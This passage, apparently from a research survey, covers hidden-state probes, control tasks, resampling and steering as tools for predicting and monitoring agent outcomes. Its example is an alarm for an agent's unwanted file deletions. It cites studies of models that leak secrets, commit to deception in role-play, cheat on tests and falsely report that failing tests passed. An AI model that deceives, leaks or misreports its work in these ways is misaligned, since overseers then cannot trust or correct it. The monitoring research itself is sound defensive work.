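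How well a text monitor compares with a probe depends on whether the monitor was trained on the task. In Raghav's test, a probe of hidden states caught 82% of the leaking calls, while a commercial text monitor with no training on the task caught 26% at a similar false-alarm rate. This gap is weak evidence of an advantage for hidden states, because a classifier trained on the same calls using only weighted word counts (TF-IDF) came close to the probe. Other comparisons gave similar results.

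| Prediction | Probe, AUC | Trained text classifier, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Raghav: leak in this call, Qwen3-32B test episodes | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Sinha: unsafe tool call, unseen user tasks | 0.795 | 0.780 |
| Kirin: correct answer, first set of questions | 0.758 | 0.770 |
| Kirin: correct answer, pairs from one question | 0.740 | 0.719 |

The 0.770 scored by Kirin's text classifier, a fine-tuned language model, depended on how the responses were labelled. When Kirin labelled each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, the text classifier fell to 0.523 while the probe scored 0.777. Jia and colleagues found no advantage for probes in the first 20% of an agent's reasoning, where their difference from word counts ranged from −0.07 to +0.03. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of a written answer match or beat probes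 on hidden states.

Hidden states do help predict some outcomes. In another of Gao's tests, a probe predicted whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request before the reply began. It caught 71.9% of refusals with 1.8% false alarms, while a monitor built from the text and a larger model's forecasts caught 61.3% with 4.7% false alarms. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast between outcomes. Hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by about 3 percentage points or less, but improved predictions of whether a model would refuse or make something up by 7.4 points over word counts. Unlike refusal, which is the model's own behavior, correctness also depends on facts that the model may not represent.

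*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors of the same kind on different computations. Each monitor was a small trained addition to the model, used to detect whether a user's hint or a planted instruction had changed the model's answer. The researchers trained one monitor on the model's original hidden states. They trained others on the hidden states from running the model on a paraphrase of the conversation, the same words in another format, or the same conversation with an extra opening instruction. The monitor with the original hidden states performed best in every setting, but its AUC was at most 0.014 higher than that of the strongest alternative. Its advantage was larger on examples where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour. The monitors' input included the finished answer, so the experiment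 does not measure early warning, but it suggests that most of a monitor's success can come from the content of a conversation.

### Control tasks, shuffled labels and planted signals

A flexible classifier can learn even meaningless labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring how easily a probe does this by using a *control task*. The researcher replaces the real labels with random ones, for instance by giving each distinct word a random part of speech, and trains the same kind of probe on them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A large difference suggests that the hidden states encode the property, while a small one leaves it unclear what the probe has used, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

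Selectivity, the gap between a method's accuracy on real labels and on random ones, can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That made it the least selective method in the comparison, but another experiment in the paper gave evidence against that ranking. Random labels may be easy to learn partly because the hidden states identify each word so well, and not only because the classifier is powerful.

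For precursors, the random labels should preserve the shortcut the researcher is most worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of thought will still lead to the right answer after researchers transplant them. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they detected more than position. The engineer can do the same by shuffling the deletion labels among runs of one prompt that have reached the same token, keeping each run whole.

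A single shuffle is not enough, because its result varies by chance. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the shuffle ten times and averages the results. Kirin's probes for ranking finished answers scored between 0.33 and 0.42 on shuffled labels when chance was 0.28, and Kirin did not find out why. With one shuffle per probe, it is hard to tell whether the cause was luck or a flaw in the procedure. To support a p-value of 0.01, the engineer needs at least 99 shuffles and must repeat the whole analysis on each one, including any search for the best layer or feature.

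An engineer can test the whole procedure on data that contain no signal. One way is to replace the probe's scores with random numbers that drift at the same speed, as Jeay-Bizot and colleagues did with pink noise, and check that no early warning appears. A task that the model cannot do serves a similar purpose. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* asks a model to follow an ant's moves on a grid and judge its final position. On paths too long for the model to track silently, a probe for the right position scored only 0.58, compared with 0.70 on short paths.

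Researchers can plant a signal, as Han and colleagues did, to check for the opposite error, a procedure too weak to find anything. Before relying on their monitors, Oldfield and colleagues added a fixed random vector to the hidden states, with a randomly chosen sign. The monitors learned to detect the sign, even though the text contained no trace of it.

Even a probe that passes this check can fail for reasons other than an absent signal. Training may not have converged, as with some of Han and colleagues' probes for the next mention. The training examples may be built around the wrong question, as in Sinha's first experiment. There may also be too few runs. On a second version of the Ouro model, Kirin's probe picked the correct answer in 57% of 102 pairs, with a 95% interval from 46% to 67%. Kirin calls this unresolved because the interval is consistent with both no signal and a useful one.

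### A study plan for the deletion alarm

Suppose the engineer's 10,000 runs, which include 100 deletions, consist of 20 runs on each of 500 prompts. Before looking at any scores, the engineer writes down what counts as an unwanted deletion, sets the time of each deletion at the first token of its command, and has someone who can't see the scores label the runs. The engineer then splits the prompts into 300 for training, 100 for setting the threshold and 100 for a single final test.

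The training prompts should contain about 60 deletions. For each, the engineer draws four controls from runs of the same prompt that are still at risk, two at the same token and two just before a harmless command. More controls would help little, because the variance of the comparison is roughly proportional to 1 + 1/m for m controls per deletion. Going from one control to four reduces it by 38%, but going from four to twenty reduces it by only another 16%. The engineer can save the text of every run and compute hidden states later for only the runs needed. Storing hidden states for every run would take about 100 gigabytes per layer, at 2,000 tokens per run and 2,560 two-byte numbers per token.

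On these matched moments, the engineer trains the probe and the text classifier, then repeats the training with shuffled labels and with a planted signal. If the probe finds the planted signal but does no better with the real labels than with shuffled ones, the study can stop there. Otherwise, the engineer fixes the layer, the checkpoints and the window of k tokens, and sets the alarm threshold on the second group of prompts. Taking one run from each prompt gives about 100 independent harmless runs, enough to certify a false-alarm rate of 5% per run. Certifying a rate of 1% would require 299 runs, and 0.1% would require 2,995.

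In the final test, the engineer scores every run on the remaining prompts at every checkpoint. If that takes too much compute, the engineer can score all the deletion runs and a random sample of the others, but each sampled run must be weighted by the number of runs it represents. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* makes this point about medical studies that match controls to cases. The engineer reports the hit rate, precision, false alarms per run and warning time for both the probe and the text classifier, and the AUC within prompts. The engineer also scores runs in which users asked for the deletion, to check whether the alarm sounds when nothing is wrong.

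The test prompts will contain only about 20 deletions. If the alarm catches 16 of them, the 95% interval for its hit rate runs from 56% to 94%, which is too wide to tell a good alarm from a mediocre one. About 62 deletions are needed to narrow the interval to about ten points either side of 80%, and the number of runs needed to find them depends on the base rate of deletions.

| Base rate of deletions | Test runs for 62 deletions | Tokens, at 2,000 per run |
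|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6,200 | 12 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 62,000 | 124 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 620,000 | 1.2 billion |

These figures assume that the deletions are independent. If most of them come from a handful of prompts, the engineer needs more prompts as well as more runs. Comparisons within prompts are harder still, because they need prompts with both outcomes. If a prompt leads to a deletion in 5% of runs, there is about a 36% chance that 20 runs will include none. The engineer can generate extra runs on prompts that have already produced a deletion. This is fair for ranking new runs of the same prompt, but it would overstate how often deletions happen.

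The engineer can also write riskier prompts, as Raghav did by having a second agent press for the secret. That makes deletions easy to collect, but the measured hit rate then applies only to deletions under those conditions, and these may look different inside the model from accidents in ordinary work. The false-alarm rate should still come from ordinary runs, which are plentiful.

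## What resampling and steering reveal about when an outcome was settled

An alarm that sounds before an agent deletes a file may still be too late if the deletion is almost certain by then. Resampling continuations from a given token measures how likely the outcome already is at that point, without changing the model. Researchers often cite steering as evidence of when an outcome was settled, but resampling measures this more directly.

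### Estimating the chance of an outcome

Resampling estimates pₜ, the chance that a run ends in the outcome given its first t tokens. It works as follows:

1. Take a finished run and cut it after token t.
2. Have the model generate N new continuations from that prefix, with the same sampling settings as before.
3. Count the share that end in the outcome.
4. Repeat at other tokens along the run.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied this idea token by token in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They found many places where changing one token, sometimes only a punctuation mark, led to very different answers.

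The standard error of each estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). With p = 0.5 and N = 100 it is 0.05, so the true value behind a measured 50% could easily be 42% or 58%. Bigelow and colleagues point out in their later work that the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. The table shows how much sampling is needed for one run of 2,000 tokens, cut every 50 tokens.

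| Continuations per cut (N) | Largest standard error | Tokens to generate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 million |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.66 million |
| 50 | 0.07 | 2.1 million |
| 100 | 0.05 | 4.1 million |
| 400 | 0.025 | 16.4 million |

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) used 16 continuations per prefix. Merrill and Srivastava (2026) used 50 in *The Point of No Return*, generating about 91.5 billion tokens to study 100,000 runs. Resampling a coding agent takes additional work because the engineer must restore the files to their earlier state before each continuation, in case the previous one deleted them.

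The continuations also need a token limit as large as the original run's. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) cut off two small models' reasoning on maths problems at various points and allowed 1,024 more tokens from each cut. One model, Ministral-3, appeared to have sudden breakthroughs partway through. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from prefixes of only 16 tokens. The apparent breakthroughs were the points where the remaining reasoning first fitted within 1,024 tokens.

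### Defining commitment forwards

A researcher who can estimate pₜ can define commitment without knowing how the run ended, as the first token at which pₜ reaches a set level, such as 0.95. Up to 5% of the runs that reach this level will end some other way, and they still count as committed. Zhang and colleagues and Okcu and colleagues instead dated commitment by the last change in the model's preference, which a researcher can identify only after the run has finished.

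The two definitions can give very different times for when an outcome was settled. In the game of 1,000 fair coin tosses, the winner takes the lead for good within the first half in 50% of games. But in the median game, neither player's chance of winning reaches 95% until about three-quarters of the tosses are over.

The forward definition also gives an engineer a way to check the results. If at least 95% of the runs that reach the level end in a deletion, and 100 of 10,000 runs end in a deletion, then at most about 105 runs can have reached the level. An engineer who finds 400 committed runs has overestimated pₜ in many of them.

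Choosing the first estimate to reach 0.95 is a form of selection, so overestimates are likely. Suppose the true chance of a deletion is 0.90 at all 40 cuts in a run. With 100 continuations per cut, a single estimate reaches 0.95 about 6% of the time, but at least one of the 40 does 91% of the time. The engineer would probably record a commitment at a token where nothing happened. The error is larger with fewer samples. Bulut calculates that a prefix with a true success rate of 50% will produce at least three successes in four attempts 31% of the time.

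The remedy is to draw fresh continuations at the chosen token and estimate pₜ from those alone. In the example, the new estimates would average 0.90. Bulut drew four more continuations for some of the doubtful cases and required at least six successes among the eight. This confirmed 13 of 16 candidates for one model and rejected the other model's only candidate. But pooling the old and new draws keeps some of the bias from the first selection. A prefix with a true success rate of 50% that has already passed the first test will pass the pooled test 39% of the time, compared with 31% if only the new draws count.

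In *Expanding LLM Reasoning*, Atri and Luo (2026) restarted reasoning runs at many steps to find where a restart helped most. Across five combinations of model and benchmark, the steps they picked as best beat the average step by 14.25 percentage points when they used the same eight continuations to pick and score them. The advantage fell to 4.25 points when they picked with four continuations and scored with the other four. Picking with four continuations is also less accurate than picking with eight, so not all of the drop comes from removing selection bias.

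Merrill and Srivastava searched for sudden commitments to deception. Their models played characters such as a card player who can bluff or a seller who knows about a car's defects. The researchers didn't ask the models to lie, but the characters could gain by lying. For each deceptive run, the researchers looked for the earliest sentence after which more than half of the continuations were deceptive, then took more estimates around the largest jump in the share of deceptive continuations. They counted a rise of more than 0.3 in that share from one sentence to the next as a commitment.

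The researchers chose these runs for their deceptive endings, so pₜ must finish at 1 and some rise is guaranteed. Only its sharpness is informative. A jump of 0.3 is about three standard errors, so with around 14 comparisons per run, noise alone should produce such a jump in roughly 2% of runs. The researchers found such jumps in 16.0% of deceptive runs by GPT-OSS-20B and in 58.2% of those by a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so most of the jumps are probably real. But in many other deceptive runs, the chance of deception must have risen in smaller steps or started high, so no single sentence marks the decision.

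### What a forced answer leaves out

Forced answering takes much less compute than resampling because it needs only one short answer per prefix. It measures what the model would answer if it had to stop, which can differ from what it will answer if it continues.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separated the answer a model gives when forced to answer early from the answer it gives when allowed to continue. They took 90 points at which a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 could already give the right answer, and inserted a sentence claiming that it had made an error and that some wrong answer was correct. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, it was right only 32.2% of the time. When they let the model continue, it finished with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. A researcher who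 used forced answers to date the model's commitment would therefore have recorded changes of answer that the model almost always reversed.

They also examined every run in which the model had a right answer within its first 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the run ended. New continuations from these 379 points lost the answer 3.6% of the time. Twelve of the original runs ended with a wrong answer, and new continuations from those 12 points kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time. A researcher who studied only the failures would conclude that further reasoning loses a right answer about half the time. Even in those runs, the failure was not yet settled at that point, because almost half of the new continuations avoided it.

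*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* forces the model to answer after each sentence of its reasoning to find the largest jump in its confidence. The researchers call this jump the commitment boundary and treat the reasoning after it as having little or no effect on the answer. The boundary often came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for Gemma 4, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

They tested the boundary in gpt-oss-20b by changing some of the numbers in its reasoning on competition maths problems. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and forced an answer there, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

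This is good evidence that the earlier steps contribute more to the answer, but the comparison is uneven. In the second condition, the model could still read the intact reasoning before the boundary, while in the first it had no other reasoning to use. The researchers also kept only runs in which the model was wrong without reasoning and reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by at least 0.5, so every run contained a substantial rise at some point. They acknowledge that these filters bias the sample, and that the forcing phrase may push the model towards an answer it would otherwise have reconsidered. Sampling new continuations from the boundary would show how often it reconsiders.

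### Steering while alternatives remain open

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) combined resampling with steering. They studied Llama-3.2 3B Instruct on four questions where its most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten attempts. At each token of one response, they substituted the most likely alternative tokens, sampled continuations from each, and weighted the final answers by the probability of the token that led to them. This gave an estimated probability for each possible answer at every point in the response.

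They then built a steering vector for a chosen answer by sampling 500 responses that ended in that answer and 500 that did not, and subtracting one group's average hidden state from the other's. Starting at each token in turn, they added the vector to all later tokens, sampled ten continuations, and measured how much more often the chosen answer appeared than without steering.

In one example, the right answer to a question about the sale of a book was a 3% profit. At token 114 the model wrote "loss", and the chance of the right answer fell sharply. Steering towards that answer had worked fairly well until that token, when it almost stopped working. Across the tokens of this response, steering success correlated with the chance of getting the right answer without steering (R = 0.57, with both on a logarithmic scale). The average correlation over the four questions was 0.64.

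Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer. Much of this pattern could appear even if the hidden state never became harder to steer. Suppose steering always adds 2 to the log-odds of an answer. An answer with a 50% chance then rises to 88%, while one with a 1% chance rises only to 7%. Steering from a later token also affects fewer tokens, although that would produce a gradual decline rather than a sudden drop at one word.

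The vector came from late in the responses, around token 200 in this example, where the text had probably already stated the answer, so the vector might represent the answer's wording more than a choice between answers. But if it worked only by inserting those words at the end, it should have kept working after token 114.

The researchers also tested whether the model's hidden states contain the resampled probabilities. They trained probes to predict these probabilities and scored them by KL divergence, where lower is better and zero is a perfect prediction. Averaged over ten questions, a probe on Llama's own hidden states scored 0.11. A probe on the hidden states of another model, Gemma-2 2B, processing the same text scored 0.19, and always predicting the most likely answer scored 0.85. Most of the information could therefore be recovered from the text by another model, as in the comparisons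 with text classifiers. Llama's own states did better, but Gemma is smaller and may extract less from the text. The test may also have been easy, because the probes' training and test tokens could be close neighbours with nearly the same probabilities.

In a harder test, Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four of their scenarios and used them to predict commitments to deception in the fifth. Probes on hidden states had AUCs between 0.645 and 0.714 across the four models, while word-based classifiers had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54. This suggests that hidden states contain some general sign of a commitment. The probes did not give advance warning, however, because they had access to the sentence where the jump occurred.

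### The logic and controls of steering

If adding a vector changes the output more than suitable controls do, that direction can affect the output at the strength tested. The experiment does not show that the model's own state along that direction produced the outcomes in the original runs. It also does not show when the outcome was settled, because steering from the end of the prompt onwards may change something that matters only much later.

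One reason for caution is that steering a hidden state much further along a direction than it varies among unsteered runs creates states that the model never reaches by itself. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues needed steering about ten times as strong as the natural rise in task badness. To test a state's natural role, a researcher can measure how much it varies at the same token between runs of one prompt and keep the steering within that range. The researcher can also use *patching*, which replaces part of the hidden state in one run with the corresponding part from another run that ended differently.

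Steering experiments need a control of equal strength, usually a random vector of the same length, to show how much disruption alone changes the output. This matters most when there are only two possible answers, as in Cox and colleagues' experiments, where strong random vectors flipped about half of the answers. But the model may be largely insensitive to a random direction, so a steering vector can easily have a larger effect than this control.

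Merrill and Srivastava used tougher controls when they patched a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In GPT-OSS-20B, replacing the heads' activity with activity from an honest continuation cut the probability of the deceptive sentence by 77.3% in scenarios they had not used to choose the heads. Patching random heads cut it by up to about 27%, and adding a direction averaged from unrelated runs cut it by 50.6%. With only the random-head control, the effect would have looked much more specific than it is.

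Steering can also damage the text or the model's ability to deliberate, and that damage may be what changes the outcome. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' strongest steering stopped the cheating but led the model to report that failing tests had passed. A researcher should therefore check fluency, length and accuracy on unrelated questions, and confirm that steering at zero strength changes nothing. Early experiments with Gemma 3 1B in *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) failed this last check because the steering software altered the output even at zero strength, and the researchers discarded the results. In the corrected experiment, steering changed the model's choice between two sources in 28 of 960 responses, against 2 for a random vector, and changed the wording in 83, against 39.

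Brief steering combined with resampling gives better evidence about timing. Merrill and Srivastava took prefixes just before a commitment to deception, steered only the next 50 tokens, and let the model finish without steering. The share of deceptive continuations fell from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. The outcome was not yet settled at those prefixes, since a short intervention could still shift it. The effect was modest, perhaps because the model could return to the deception once steering stopped.

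### A state that tracks a preference without being its source

In their main experiment, Assefa and Cho gave Qwen3.5-0.8B a question and two documents with incompatible answers. The model often picked one without mentioning the conflict. In the layer 13 hidden state, averaged over the tokens where the model gave its answer, one direction identified the chosen document with an AUC of 0.994. Without steering, the model followed the second document in 51.5% of cases. Adding the direction raised that rate to 74.7%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 32.2%. Random vectors left the rate between 51.0% and 52.3%.

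Despite these results, the model may make its choice before layer 13. The researchers traced a closely related signal, the combined activity of about 156 neurons that feed into the layer-13 direction. This signal predicted the chosen document well and correlated strongly with the direction (r = 0.879). They also converted the hidden state at each layer into word probabilities and compared the probabilities of the two answers' first words. Across 30 questions, a preference for one word appeared at a median depth of 4.5 layers, before the neurons' signal, which appeared at a median depth of 11.

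The signal tracked the choice very well but appeared after the preference, so Assefa and Cho call it a "downstream commitment readout" and not the first site of the preference. When they tried to change the model's behaviour by altering the sparse signal itself, the behaviour stayed close to normal. The evidence on order is preliminary, because the method applies a conversion designed for the final layer to much earlier layers.

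Comparing layers shows the order of computation within a single token, but not how many tokens before the answer the model formed its preference. Probes at the end of the prompt and at the first token of the response were much weaker than those around the answer. The direction that steered the choice so effectively was therefore most readable when the model was already writing its answer.

### Does successful steering rule out a by-product?

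Steering experiments give supporters of the early-decision view a strong reply to these doubts. Cox and colleagues and *Therefore I am. I Think* changed answers and actions by steering along directions they had read from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Changing a mere by-product would not change the answer, so those directions must have something to do with how the model chooses.

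With good controls, this argument rules out a by-product in the strict sense of a state with no effect on the output. It does not show that the choice originates in that state, because changing a state that only carries an earlier choice could also change the output. The added vector may also change how the model interprets the question, as it may have done in the "Baby Shark" run, and the model may then choose as it normally would.

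A state can influence an outcome that is not yet settled. If 99% of continuations from a prompt lead to the same answer, and changing the state by an amount that occurs naturally reverses it, the state is probably helping to maintain a settled answer. If the continuations split evenly, the same reversal shows only that the state can influence an answer that is still open. Zur and colleagues' results suggest that steering succeeds more easily when the answer is still open. Flip rates alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but a researcher could do so by sampling 100 continuations from each prompt before steering.

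A model that always gives the same answer to a prompt may not have settled on that answer early. Han and colleagues' model almost always solved its puzzles, but a probe could not read the answers from the prompt, so the model apparently still had to compute each one.

The early-decision view is better supported when the answer can be read from the model's internal state at the prompt, steering changes the answer, and removing the reasoning does not. Cox and colleagues' anachronism questions nearly meet all three conditions. But misleading reasoning often changed those answers, so an answer the model reached early could still depend on what it wrote next.
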